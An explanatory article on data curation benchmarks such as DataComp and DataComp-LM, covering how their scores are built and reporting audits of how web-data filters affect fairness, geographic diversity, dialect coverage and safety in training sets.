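# Measuring safety, fairness and diversity side effects in data curation benchmarks

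## How data curation benchmarks work and what they score

A data curation benchmark compares training datasets for machine-learning models. The organisers fix the model, the training recipe and the amount of computation, and entrants supply the datasets. Each dataset gets the score of the model trained on it. Most machine-learning benchmarks instead fix the data and let researchers compete on the model. Two prominent curation benchmarks are DataComp (2023), for models that match images with captions, and DataComp-LM (2024), for language models.

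Besides accuracy, the winning filters affect whose language and photographs stay in the training set, how much abusive text a model is trained on, and which stereotypes it can learn. A side effect here is a change in safety, fairness or diversity that a curation choice causes and that the score's designers did not intend to measure.

### Why developers filter the web

Training sets at this scale usually begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, much of which is poor training material. *DATACOMP* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the image benchmark, gives the example of an image of a bicycle captioned "IMG_2187.jpg". A model learns nothing about bicycles from that pair, but training on it takes as much compute as training on a good one. Developers also filter to reduce pornography, abuse and duplicate pages, and to remove copies of the questions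 that will later be used to test the model.

The tools are mostly crude, because they have to run over billions of items:

- A word list drops, or keeps, any document that contains a listed term. One of DataComp's filters keeps captions that mention the name of a class in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.
- Language identification software guesses the language of a text, and the filter then keeps one language, which in these benchmarks means English.
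- Rules about form remove very short captions, tiny images, or pages that repeat themselves.
- A quality classifier is a small model that scores how closely a document resembles text its designers consider good. DataComp-LM's best baseline uses one that learned from answers to instructions and from popular posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. It keeps about the top tenth of documents.
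- A toxicity classifier scores text as obscene, insulting, threatening or sexually explicit, and the filter removes whatever passes a threshold.
- A CLIP-score filter handles image-caption pairs. CLIP is a model that learns to match images with captions by turning both into lists of numbers, which point in similar directions when the two belong together. The filter keeps the pairs whose directions agree closely enough.
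- Deduplication removes exact or near copies, either of other training items or of test items.

### From pool to ranking

A curation benchmark starts from a candidate pool, a large uncurated collection from which entrants select data. For DataComp, Gadre and colleagues gathered about 88 billion image links with captions from Common Crawl's archives for 2014 to 2022. They tried to download about 40 billion of the images and obtained 16.8 billion image-caption pairs. Before any participant saw the data, they used one classifier to screen the captions for toxicity and another to screen the images for explicit content, which together removed about 19 percent of the pairs. They then removed near-copies of the test images, drew 12.8 billion pairs at random from the rest, and set the download software to blur faces.

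The DataComp pool is therefore uncurated only in a relative sense. Every entrant starts with data that has already been cleaned, so a DataComp ranking cannot show how the toxicity filter affected the models. In a manual check, Gadre and colleagues found that the text classifier struggled with multilingual content, acronyms and innuendo. Their image classifier, at the threshold they chose, flagged 14.4 percent of a 40,000-image sample, while Google's commercial detector flagged 3.5 percent. A strict filter is defensible for a public dataset scraped from the web, but this one removed a lot of possibly harmless material before the contest began.

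In the main track, entrants next choose one of four pool sizes (12.8 million, 128 million, 1.28 billion or 12.8 billion pairs) and submit a list of the pairs to keep. A second track allows outside data. The organisers' code then trains a CLIP model from scratch on the selected data, and entrants may not change the architecture, settings or number of steps. One training run takes about 4 GPU-hours at the smallest scale and about 40,000 at the largest.

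The model sees a fixed number of examples, whatever the size of the dataset. Someone who keeps 6.4 billion of the 12.8 billion pairs gets two passes over them, and someone who keeps 3.2 billion gets four. A stricter filter produces cleaner data, but the model trains on each pair more times.

The finished model goes through 38 tests without further training. For most of them it has to pick, from a list of class names written out as captions, the one that best fits an image. The images range from pets and traffic signs to satellite views and tumour tissue. At the largest scale Gadre and colleagues obtained these results for their own filters:

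| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 0.621 |
| English captions with a minimum CLIP score | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 0.636 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 0.650 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score, and images similar to ImageNet's | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 0.663 |

Filtering out nearly nine-tenths of the pool raised ImageNet accuracy by 6.9 points. Gadre and colleagues also tried random subsets as a control, and these never helped, so the gain comes from which data the filter keeps rather than from having less data.

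Entrants may not use the test images, but they may use the names of the test classes and the training images from the same tasks. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an account of one entry, describes a filter that retrieves training samples for the target tasks and rebalances the data accordingly. It beat DataComp's best baseline by more than 4 percent on the 38-task average. This is within the rules and probably good engineering, but it shows that a filter can raise its score by shifting the dataset towards whatever the tests contain. The benchmark offers no comparable incentive to keep material that no test covers.

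DataComp-LM (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same protocol to text. It provides a pool of about 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl and fixed recipes for training models of roughly 400 million to 7 billion parameters. Entrants either filter the pool or mix in sources of their own.

*DataComp-VLM* (Farina, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026) extends the format to models that take in images and text together, with 160 source datasets and up to 52 tests. It found that the proportions in which sources are mixed matter more than filtering, which is a reason to look for side effects from the whole data recipe (sources, filters and proportions). In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), the participants are AI agents. An agent submits a subset, and a program trains the target model with settings the agent cannot change. The tasks include DataComp's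 smallest filtering track. Because an agent can try many filters to raise its score, what the score leaves out matters more.

### What goes into the score

DataComp's headline score is a plain average. Each of the 38 tasks has one preferred metric $m_i$, most often accuracy, and the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{38}\sum_{i=1}^{38} m_i$$

This average includes more than capability. Three of the 38 tasks score accuracy on the world region or household income group where the model does worst, instead of overall accuracy. Two of those, Dollar Street and GeoDE, are included to measure diversity. Gadre and colleagues also tested for demographic bias on photographs of faces, but kept those results out of the average.

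Each worst-group task has little weight in the average. If a filter lowered a model's score on one of them by ten points, the average would fall by about a quarter of a point, much less than the 1.3 points between the last two filters in the table. An entrant who looks only at the average can miss even larger losses. At the second-largest scale, the filter that looks for ImageNet class names in captions raised the average from 0.437 to 0.466, but performance on the retrieval tasks (finding the right image for a caption, and the reverse) dropped from 0.419 to 0.352.

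Gadre and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between ImageNet accuracy and the overall average, although some individual tasks correlate negatively with ImageNet. The overall ranking is therefore close to an ImageNet ranking, and the negatively correlated tasks have little effect on it.

DataComp-LM has 53 tasks and a more careful way of adding them up. Guessing gets a model 25 percent on a four-option question and 50 percent on a yes-or-no question, so raw accuracies do not compare well. Li and colleagues rescale each one. For accuracy $a_i$ and chance level $r_i$, the centred accuracy is

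$$c_i = \frac{a_i - r_i}{1 - r_i}$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. A model that gets half of a set of three-option questions right scores 0.25. They report three figures: "Core", the mean centred accuracy over 22 tasks that give a steady signal even for small models; "Extended", the same mean over all 53; and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across school and professional subjects.

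The full list includes four entries on bias and privacy: BBQ, a test of social bias; Winogender, a test of how models interpret pronouns, with separate entries for female and male pronouns; and a task of classifying text by whether it contains sensitive information. These make up about 7.5 percent of Extended, but none of them is in the other two headline figures, Core and MMLU, so an entrant who tunes a filter on Core will not see results on them.

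These tests also measure less than their names suggest. BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. According to AIMS's *BBQ*, a Stanford group's page on the test, every question appears in two versions, one that leaves out the facts needed to answer it and one that supplies them. When the facts are missing, the correct answer is that one cannot tell. Plain accuracy counts all wrong answers the same, so it doesn't show whether the model chose the stereotyped person each time or erred in both directions. Separate Winogender results for female and male pronouns could reveal a gap, but averaging them hides it, since 90 and 50 percent give the same average as 70 and 70. The privacy task measures whether a model can recognise sensitive text, not whether it reveals such text.

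Li and colleagues list fairness, multilinguality and safety among the areas into which their benchmark should expand. Gadre and colleagues call their fairness evaluations preliminary and hope that others will examine the biases and risks of their data. DataComp treats safety mainly as a condition of entry and does not rank entries by the safety of the resulting models. Its organisers clean the pool in advance, and in the track for outside data they reserve the right to run their own safety checks and disqualify an entry.

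### How far a ranking holds

A ranking belongs to the training budget that produced it. Gadre and colleagues checked this in several ways, and much of the news is good: doubling the batch size barely changed the order of their filters, and neither did a different model architecture. Between pairs of scales the rank correlations lay between 0.71 and 0.90, which is high enough to be useful and low enough to leave room for reversals. (*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, a 2025 paper, takes up the same worry for language models with 23 data recipes.)

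Longer training can reverse a filter's benefit. At the smallest scale with the standard budget, the top 30 percent of pairs by CLIP score gave an average of 0.173, against 0.132 for the unfiltered pool. With ten times as many steps, the unfiltered pool came out ahead, 0.196 to 0.188. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports a similar reversal in text, using filters from DataComp-LM's baseline. The unfiltered pool overtakes the filtered sets once the model is large enough and trains for long enough, but with a model of 15 million parameters it showed no sign of overtaking most of them. There is therefore no good reason to assume that a filter's side effects stay the same when the training budget changes.

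### Three ways to measure a side effect

Researchers can examine what a filter removes, how a model behaves after training on the filtered data, or how outcomes vary across many datasets. Each approach gives a different kind of evidence about cause.

An audit examines the filter alone. The auditor runs it over documents from known groups, such as speakers of a dialect or residents of a country, and calculates the pass rate, which is the share of each group's data that the filter keeps. Suppose a group wrote 2 percent of the pool, and the filter keeps 10 percent of its documents and 20 percent of everyone else's. The group's share falls to about 1 percent. The cause of the removal is certain because the filter is a fixed rule and those documents failed it, but an audit cannot show whether a model behaves differently afterwards. The group labels tend to be the least reliable part, because the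 auditor often has to infer them from names, places or vocabulary. An audit of a filter on DataComp's published pool also misses the fifth of the pairs that were removed before publication.

In a controlled training run, the researcher trains two models that differ only in their data and tests both for the behaviour in question. Apart from random variation between runs, any difference comes from the data, but the comparison doesn't show which feature of the data caused it. For example, DataComp's best baseline keeps only English captions, favours images that look like ImageNet's, and trains on each remaining pair about nine times, whereas training on the unfiltered pool uses each pair once. Any of these differences could cause a change in behaviour, and further runs can separate them. A random subset of the same size controls for repetition. An inverse filter, which might remove the least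 toxic documents instead of the most toxic, tests whether the direction of the filter matters. Each extra run takes as much compute as the first, so experimenters tend to work with small models, and their findings may not carry over to large ones.

Comparisons across many datasets show how widely a behaviour varies and whether it rises or falls with capability. They can reuse existing models, which reduces the need to train new ones, and they are useful for finding patterns that no one had thought to test. They are weak evidence about causes because datasets differ in source, language, size and filtering all at once. Even when every model shares one training recipe, a researcher can attribute a difference to the dataset but not to any single property of it. When the models also differ in design or in post-training (the instruction, preference and reinforcement training that follows the main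 run), the difference may not come from the data at all.

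## DataComp's tests of geographic diversity and fairness

DataComp's paper reports results on four datasets that bear on diversity or fairness. Dollar Street and GeoDE contain photographs of everyday objects from around the world, and both are among the 38 tasks whose average score determines the ranking. FairFace and UTKFace contain photographs of faces and do not affect the ranking. Gadre and colleagues tested only two models on them, although their paper covers more than three hundred baseline experiments.

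| Dataset | Task for the model | Measure | In the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | Name a household object (58 classes) | Top-5 accuracy for the income group with the worst result | Yes |
| GeoDE | Name an everyday object (40 classes) | Accuracy for the world region with the worst result | Yes |
| FairFace, UTKFace | Choose a race, gender or age for a face | Accuracy, for gender also by race | No |
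| FairFace, UTKFace | Choose between race-and-gender labels and insulting ones | Share of each race category given an insulting label | No |

Top-5 accuracy gives the model credit if the right answer is among its five best guesses.

### Household objects by income and region

The two object datasets differ in who took the pictures. Dollar Street's photographers, some professional and some volunteers, sought out poor and remote homes, according to *DIG In* (2023), a study of generated images that uses both datasets. GeoDE's pictures come from residents of six world regions, who had to submit sharp pictures in which the object was unobstructed and filled at least a quarter of the frame. *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance* (2024) infers that Dollar Street probably has more variation in income than GeoDE. DataComp's version of GeoDE has no income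 groups, so it cannot show directly whether a model does worse on poor households.

For both datasets the score uses the accuracy of the worst group. A related quantity is the gap between that group and the average. If $a_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$ and $\bar{a}$ the average accuracy, then

$$a_{\text{worst}} = \min_g a_g, \qquad \text{gap} = \bar{a} - a_{\text{worst}}$$

Worst-group accuracy can improve while the gap between the worst group and the average widens. Suppose a new filter raises average accuracy from 70 to 80 percent and accuracy on the poorest homes from 55 to 60 percent. The filter's score on this task rises by five points, even though the gap has grown from 15 points to 20. Scoring worst-group accuracy makes sense because a filter could shrink the gap just by making the model worse at recognising things in rich homes. But it also means a filter can raise its DataComp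 average through this task while widening the inequality the task is meant to detect.

Gadre and colleagues found that their models with higher average accuracy had a larger performance gap on Dollar Street, with the worst results for lower-income households. The gap was still smaller than that of a ResNet-50, an older kind of image classifier, trained on ImageNet. A model given extra training on Dollar Street itself did better than any of theirs.

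GeoDE showed no such trend. Its gaps were smaller, accuracy rose steadily in all six regions as the models got bigger, and the best results came close to those of a model with extra training on GeoDE. Gadre and colleagues do not conclude that their models are free of geographic bias, noting that ImageNet classifiers are known to have such biases and that GeoDE may not pick them up.

In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) got the same pair of results with different models. They tested 98 image models and measured the gap between accuracy on pictures from Europe, the best region, and Africa, the worst. On Dollar Street, the gap was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. Accuracy improved in both regions, but almost twice as fast in Europe. On GeoDE, a model's ImageNet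 accuracy did not predict the size of the gap. The best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0 points on Dollar Street and 6.5 on GeoDE.

Average accuracy on Dollar Street also lagged. For each point that models gained on ImageNet, they gained about half a point on Dollar Street, compared with 1.4 points on other standard tests of how well ImageNet performance carries over to new kinds of pictures. Richards and colleagues grouped the photographs by region and DataComp grouped them by income, so the two gaps measure different things. Their agreement still makes it less likely that DataComp's result is specific to its models. A benchmark that included only GeoDE would not have revealed the problem.

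Neither study shows that filtering widens the gap. DataComp compares models that differ in size and training budget as well as dataset, and the 98 models studied by Richards and colleagues differ in almost everything. The gap might grow simply because better models improve first on objects that are common online. Isolating the effect of curation would require comparing filters at a single scale within each income group, as some researchers have begun to do by training with and without an English-only filter. Richards and colleagues do have one early result in which the data clearly mattered. When they retrained only the last layer of a model on more representative pictures, the regional gap fell by more than two-thirds on both datasets. Retraining the last layer is a much smaller change than choosing a different training set, but the result suggests that the gap is not an inevitable result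 of higher accuracy.

### How little a loss moves the ranking

A ten-point loss on Dollar Street lowers a model's average over DataComp's 38 tasks by $10/38 \approx 0.26$ points. DataComp's best filter at the largest scale leads the next one by 1.3 points (0.663 against 0.650), so it would have to do about 49 points worse on Dollar Street to lose first place through that task alone. If it lost ten points on each of the three worst-group tasks (the third uses satellite images), its average would fall by 0.79 points and it would still rank first.

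A loss of 0.26 points is also too small to tell apart from chance. According to DataComp's code repository, training again with a different random seed can move the average by up to 0.006, or 0.6 points. A single task would have to fall by about 23 points to move the average that far.

On five of the 38 tasks, including two on tumour tissue and one on counting objects, every model scored close to random guessing whatever the filter, so these tasks do little to distinguish between filters. Gadre and colleagues kept them in because leaving them out made no substantial difference to their findings. Together, the five tasks have more weight in the score than the three worst-group tasks.

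An equal-weighted average lets a gain on one task offset a loss on another, which is fine for most tasks. If a filter makes a model worse at naming flowers but better at naming aircraft, the gain can reasonably offset the loss. This is much less reasonable when the loss falls on people in poor households, who don't benefit from better aircraft recognition.

The paper's tables of filter results give scores for ImageNet, variants of ImageNet, a mixed group of visual tasks, retrieval and the overall average. Dollar Street and GeoDE are in none of the first four categories, so the tables don't show how a particular filter did on them.

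### Labels for faces

*Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) describes FairFace as 108,501 faces from a collection of Flickr photographs, chosen to balance seven race categories, and UTKFace as about 20,000 faces from the web. Gadre and colleagues used both datasets to test the best model from each of DataComp's two tracks at the largest scale. In the filtering track, where entrants may only select from the pool, the best model was trained on the 1.4 billion pairs that passed both the CLIP-score and ImageNet-similarity filters. In the bring-your-own-data track, it was trained on CLIP-filtered pool data plus four outside collections, each repeated six times.

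The two models have similar average scores on the benchmark, 0.663 and 0.649, but they differ greatly on faces. The table gives their error rates on FairFace, in percent, with the filtering-track model first in each pair.

| Annotated race | Men labelled female | Women labelled male | Crime-related label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20.7 / 10.8 | 4.6 / 10.8 | 4.4 / 18.4 |
| White | 8.7 / 5.2 | 3.4 / 4.0 | 24.3 / 16.8 |
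| Indian | 9.2 / 6.8 | 5.8 / 5.8 | 8.8 / 21.5 |
| Latino/Hispanic | 9.6 / 6.6 | 3.4 / 4.0 | 14.3 / 22.9 |
| Middle Eastern | 4.3 / 2.6 | 3.5 / 3.8 | 23.7 / 20.9 |
| Southeast Asian | 17.0 / 9.8 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 7.4 / 35.3 |
| East Asian | 19.3 / 9.4 | 1.8 / 3.0 | 8.6 / 30.9 |

The filtering-track model labelled 20.7 percent of Black men as female, and nearly as large a share of East Asian men. The model with outside data made fewer such mistakes, but its error rate for Black women was more than double, 10.8 percent against 4.6. Its overall gender accuracy was still higher, 93.9 percent against 91.7, because the improvement for men was larger. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports gender accuracy above 95 percent for every race category. DataComp's filtering-track model beats that CLIP model on ImageNet by 3.7 points,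 so better object recognition did not bring better results on faces.

The last column comes from a test that Gadre and colleagues adapted from the CLIP paper. The model must match each face to one of 17 labels: 14 combinations of race and gender, such as "black woman", and three terms related to crime ("thief", "criminal", "suspicious person"). A model that picked at random would choose a crime term about 18 percent of the time. In the filtering track, the model chose one for 24.3 percent of White faces and 4.4 percent of Black faces. With outside data, the rate for Southeast Asian faces was 35.3 percent, almost five times the filtering-track rate. Rates rose for five of the seven groups and fell for White and Middle Eastern faces. On UTKFace, they rose for every group except White.

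When the insulting labels were "animal" and the names of three apes, both models chose them at most 0.2 percent of the time for any group. So the models' use of crime labels can't be explained only by a tendency to assign any label offered.

The low rate for Black faces in the filtering track is not good evidence that the model treats Black people well. The model gives each face the label that matches it best, so the result depends on how well every label matches. Captions on the web may mention race less often when the person is white, which would make "white man" a weaker match for a white man's face and "criminal" more likely to be chosen. Gadre and colleagues did not test this explanation. The CLIP paper compared results before and after adding the label "child" to its list, which illustrates that these rates depend on the label list as well as the model.

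The two training sets compared in the table differ in too many ways to show whether outside data makes a model more prejudiced. DataComp's download software blurs the faces it detects in the pool, but Gadre and colleagues used the outside collections as they came, with faces visible. One model's training images of people therefore had mostly blurred faces, while the other's also included millions of ordinary portraits. Visible faces could easily improve gender labelling and strengthen associations between faces and words like "thief", even if the data were selected in the same way.

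The outside collections also did not go through DataComp's safety filters. The model with outside data trained on those collections six times, and its pool data had not gone through the ImageNet-similarity filter. One of the collections comes from the same Flickr archive as FairFace, so the model may have trained on some of the test photographs.

A cleaner comparison would hold the selected pairs fixed and change only the blurring. Gadre and colleagues did train such models, at the second-smallest scale, to measure how blurring affects performance. For the best 30 percent of pairs by CLIP score, the average was 0.301 without blurring and 0.298 with it. They report ImageNet accuracy and the overall average for these models but no results on faces. They also report no face results for the model trained on the unfiltered pool, the natural baseline for judging a filter. Checkpoints for the main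 baselines are public, so anyone could run many of the missing tests without training anything.

Gadre and colleagues express reservations about these tests. They write that race and gender are not fixed categories, may change with how a person identifies, and are not determined by appearance. They included the tests for continuity with earlier work and to probe the models' behaviour, and they hope for better ones. They reject any use of the models for decisions about people. The CLIP paper also does not endorse classifying faces by race, age or gender in deployed systems.

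The labels are weak in practice as well as in principle. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) explains that FairFace's categories are the majority judgement of three crowd workers who looked at the picture, and it writes "black-annotated" instead of "Black" for that reason. A model's "error" is therefore a disagreement with those workers' majority judgement. Higher accuracy is also not obviously better here, as it is for recognising stoves on Dollar Street. A model that cannot tell a stranger's race from a photograph may be preferable to one that can. The filtering-track model was better than the other model at classifying FairFace images as white or non-white (86.4 percent against 76.5). Adding face-classification accuracy to DataComp's average would reward filters for strengthening an ability that its organisers don't want anyone to use. The differences in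 error rates between groups, and the crime labels, are easier to interpret as harms.

### What the organisers did before the contest

DataComp's organisers removed 3.2 billion pairs as unsafe, roughly 19 percent of those downloaded and more than twice as many as the best filter keeps. Entrants in the filtering track never see these pairs, although Ilharco (2023), in *ANNOUNCING DATACOMP*, describes the pool as a "blank slate" with as little preprocessing as possible.

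For captions, the organisers used a classifier called Detoxify, which gives separate scores between 0 and 1 for seven categories, including insults, threats, attacks on identity and sexual content. They discarded any pair whose caption scored above 0.1 in any category. In a sample of a million captions, 3.6 percent exceeded that threshold for general toxicity, and 1.4 percent or less did so for each of the other categories. A threshold of 0.01 would have flagged about a third of all captions as obscene and about a third as insulting, probably with some overlap. The organisers chose 0.1 after looking through examples, since they had no correct labels to check against.

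Entrants can filter more strictly than this but not less. The organisers understandably do not publish links to the images they flagged, but they also dropped the safety scores from the published metadata. They report no results for a model trained on the pool as it was before removal, so the effect of removal on insulting labels, or on accuracy for particular groups, is unknown. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of the CLIP-score filter, also starts from the published pool.

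Blurring is slightly different because it happens when a participant downloads the images. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that the user can turn it off with a setting. Entrants still don't compete on blurring, since an entry in the filtering track is a list of pairs to keep. The ranked filters normally all share the same blurring, so its effect can't be measured by comparing their scores.

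The blurring is also incomplete. In a check of 3,293 images from the pool, the organisers' face detector found all the clearly visible faces in about 91 percent of the images that had any. It found the central face in every FairFace validation image, whatever the annotated race, but faces are easier to detect in those pictures than in a crowded street scene. Hong and colleagues estimated from the smallest pool, a random sample of 12.8 million pairs, that the detector misses faces in at least 100 million images of the full pool. Gadre and colleagues suggest missed faces as one possible explanation for why the filtering-track model could classify faces at all, along with skin colour and clues from the rest of the picture.

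Hong and colleagues also found credit cards, passports and birth certificates in the sample they audited, and they estimate that the full pool contains at least 136,000 images of CVs belonging to people with a public presence online. None of DataComp's 38 tasks tests whether a model has learned such information. A filter would gain nothing in the ranking by removing all of it, and would lose a little if it also removed useful images.

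## Audits of whose data filters remove

A group's pass rate is the share of its data that a filter keeps. Auditors can calculate pass rates without training a model, so one audit can cover ten or more filters with little compute. Auditors have consistently found that filters change whose text and images a dataset contains. However, which groups end up with a smaller share of the dataset depends heavily on the filter, and the methods for sorting documents into groups are sometimes inaccurate enough to put the result in doubt.

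### Exclusion amplification in DataComp

*Who's in and who's out?* audits the CLIP-score filter on DataComp's smallest pool. The auditors scored the pool's 12.8 million image-caption pairs and kept the top 30 percent, or 3.84 million, as one of DataComp's baselines does. The pool has no information about who is in the pictures or who wrote the captions, so the auditors imputed (guessed) groups from words in the captions, faces in the images, the language of the text and the address of the website.

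The auditors ran 100,000 images through Rekognition, Amazon's face-analysis service. About 11,000 contained exactly one face, which Rekognition labelled male or female. Male-labelled faces outnumbered female-labelled ones by 42.1 percent before filtering and by 63.9 percent after. The auditors call this exclusion amplification, meaning that a group already rarer in the pool also passes the filter at a lower rate and so becomes rarer still.

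The size of the effect follows from the pass rates. Let $N_m$ and $N_f$ be the numbers of male-labelled and female-labelled faces in the pool, and $p_m$ and $p_f$ their pass rates. The ratio before filtering is $R = N_m / N_f$, and the ratio afterwards is

$$R' = \frac{N_m\,p_m}{N_f\,p_f} = R \times \frac{p_m}{p_f}$$

Here $R$ is 1.421 and $R'$ is 1.639, so the ratio of the pass rates is 1.153. The auditors report that the two rates differ by about 3.8 percentage points, so they are roughly 28.6 and 24.8 percent.

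A gap of less than four points thus increased the male surplus by half. In a lenient filter with pass rates of 90 and 86.2 percent, the same gap would raise the surplus only from 42 to 48 percent. But strict filters tend to score better on curation benchmarks, and the best baselines in both DataComp and DataComp-LM discard about nine-tenths of their starting data. The ratios also multiply when filters run one after another. Three filters in a row, each with a ratio of 1.153, would leave more than twice as many male-labelled faces as female-labelled ones.

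The auditors checked the result by relabelling the same faces. They used CLIP to match each face to the most similar portraits in the Chicago Face Database, whose 597 subjects reported their own gender and race, and dropped any face whose nearest portraits disagreed. About half the faces remained. The data filter kept 847 of the 3,070 male-labelled faces and 608 of the 2,444 female-labelled ones. Male-labelled faces outnumbered female-labelled ones by 25.6 percent before filtering and 39.3 percent after. This is the same direction as the original result, but the pass rates differ by only 2.7 points, and with samples of this size the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 5 points.

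Amplification does not hold for every group. When the same portraits were labelled by race, Black and Latino faces passed more often than White faces, and only Asian faces passed less often. Amplification would predict the highest pass rate for White faces, which made up about two-thirds of the total. For gender, the pattern depended on age. Female-labelled faces were more common and passed more often among those that Rekognition judged to be under 20, while the same was true of male-labelled faces above that age. The auditors reasonably take this as further support for amplification, but it also means that the overall figure for female-labelled faces combines a gain for those under 20 with a larger loss for those over 20.

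### Captions, languages and explicit content

English captions made up 35.5 percent of a random sample of the pool, and 48 percent of them passed the filter, the highest rate of any language. Since the filter keeps 30 percent of pairs overall, captions in other languages must pass at an average rate of about 20 percent, and English captions must make up about 57 percent of the pairs kept. One would expect this from CLIP, which learned from English captions. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next highest pass rates, and rarer languages tended to have lower ones.

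Pairs from websites with non-Western country domains also had lower pass rates than pairs from Western ones, and grouping websites by hosting country gave the same result. When the auditors looked only at English captions, the regional gaps shrank and some non-Western regions had high pass rates. Language therefore explains a good part of the regional gap, and a scoring model that handles more languages could help narrow it without any rule about regions.

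Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" and "transgender" passed filtering less often than captions with other identity words. Captions that mention a woman or women have a pass rate of 61 percent, twice the overall rate, but these captions are usually in English, and English captions pass often anyway. Comparing English captions with different identity words is therefore more useful. The auditors dropped "black" and "white" from the analysis because they found that these words mostly described clothes.

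A filter can also change what a dataset associates with a group while keeping a similar amount of data about each group. Captions containing "technology" or "career" were more likely to pass if they also mentioned men than if they mentioned women, while the reverse was true for "queen" and "valentines". Counting the captions that mention women would not reveal this.

The audit also found that explicit content had passed the screening DataComp's organisers did before publishing the pool. Using a web-security company's categories, the auditors found that 4,104 of about 400,000 pairs came from pornographic, violent or extremist websites. They read the captions and identified 211 as sexually explicit, 11 of which also passed the CLIP-score filter. At these rates, the full pool of 12.8 billion pairs would contain nearly 7 million explicit captions before the CLIP-score filter and perhaps 350,000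 after it, though the second estimate rests on only 11 examples. The true numbers are probably higher, since the auditors read only English captions from websites already in those categories and did not look at the images.

DataComp's screening seems to have both flagged safe content and missed unsafe content. It flagged far more images than Google's detector did, but missed obviously pornographic captions. The large number of pairs removed is therefore not evidence that the remaining pool is clean.

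### What C4's word list removed

C4, a corpus of English web pages from 2019 that developers have used to train several well-known language models, has been a good test case for audits of text filters. Its makers discarded every page containing any term from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting obscenities. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus with and without this step, so readers can separate the list's effect from that of the other cleaning rules.

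The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (7.6 percent) but 21 percent of the text, because the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those kept. One listed word is enough to remove a whole page, so a long article is more likely to be removed than a short one, whatever its subject.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small manual check, 22 percent of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The list therefore removed some harmless writing about gay people, including articles about marriage,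 but most of the removed pages that mentioned these words contained the offensive or sexual material it was meant to filter out.

The best-known result from this audit is about dialect. Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to the variety of English it most resembled, using a statistical model of word use that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and US census data. They did not try to guess each author's race.

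| Variety of English | Removed by the word list | Pass rate | Share of the finished corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 58% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 68% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 93.8% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | 92.8% | about 2% |

By the ratio rule, the list cut African American English relative to White-aligned English by 38 percent. This is also exclusion amplification, and it is much stronger than for the faces in DataComp.

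The word list is only a minor reason that C4 contains so little African American English. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) applied the same dialect model to both versions of C4 and counted about 447,000 pages in the dialect without the word list and 281,000 with it. Even without the list, the dialect would make up only 0.11 percent of the corpus. Most of the shortage comes from what people publish on the web, what Common Crawl collects, and what C4's other rules remove. Dropping the word list would improve dialect coverage, but a curator who wanted a substantial amount of this dialect would have to look for new sources.

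### Toxicity filters and mentions of women

The C4 audit covers a single word list, but Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on the same web pages, which shows how much the choice of filter matters. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from a 2024 crawl, found the names of people in them, and looked those people up in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They formed four categories based on gender, country of birth and ethnic group. "Post-colonial" covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that five of the seven filters each removed.

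| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| List of slurs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia as model | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter, Reddit-linked pages as model | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

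Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filtering affects women most holds for the filters designed to remove harmful text, but not for the quality filters, which remove more mentions of men and far more overall. Before filtering, the samples mention Western men 3.84 times as often as Western women. C4's word list raises the ratio to 3.92, and the quality filter modelled on Reddit-linked pages lowers it to 3.18. Running both would leave a larger share of women than in the original pages.

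The audit sets the quality filters aside because they do a poor job of removing harmful text. The Wikipedia-based filter, for instance, discarded 15 percent of sentences but kept more than 90 percent of those the other filters flagged. This is a good reason not to rely on a quality filter for safety, but it has no bearing on who remains in the dataset. Quality filters affect that more than the other filters do because they discard so much text.

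Some of the loss for women also has a fairly innocent explanation, which is that a list of sexual terms will naturally remove sentences about people who work in pornography. Among Western women, the harm filters removed pornographic actors most often, although this is not among the most common occupations of the women in the sample. The numbers for the word lists and toxicity classifiers also understate how much text is removed in practice, because the test removed only the offending sentence, while C4's rule removes the whole page.

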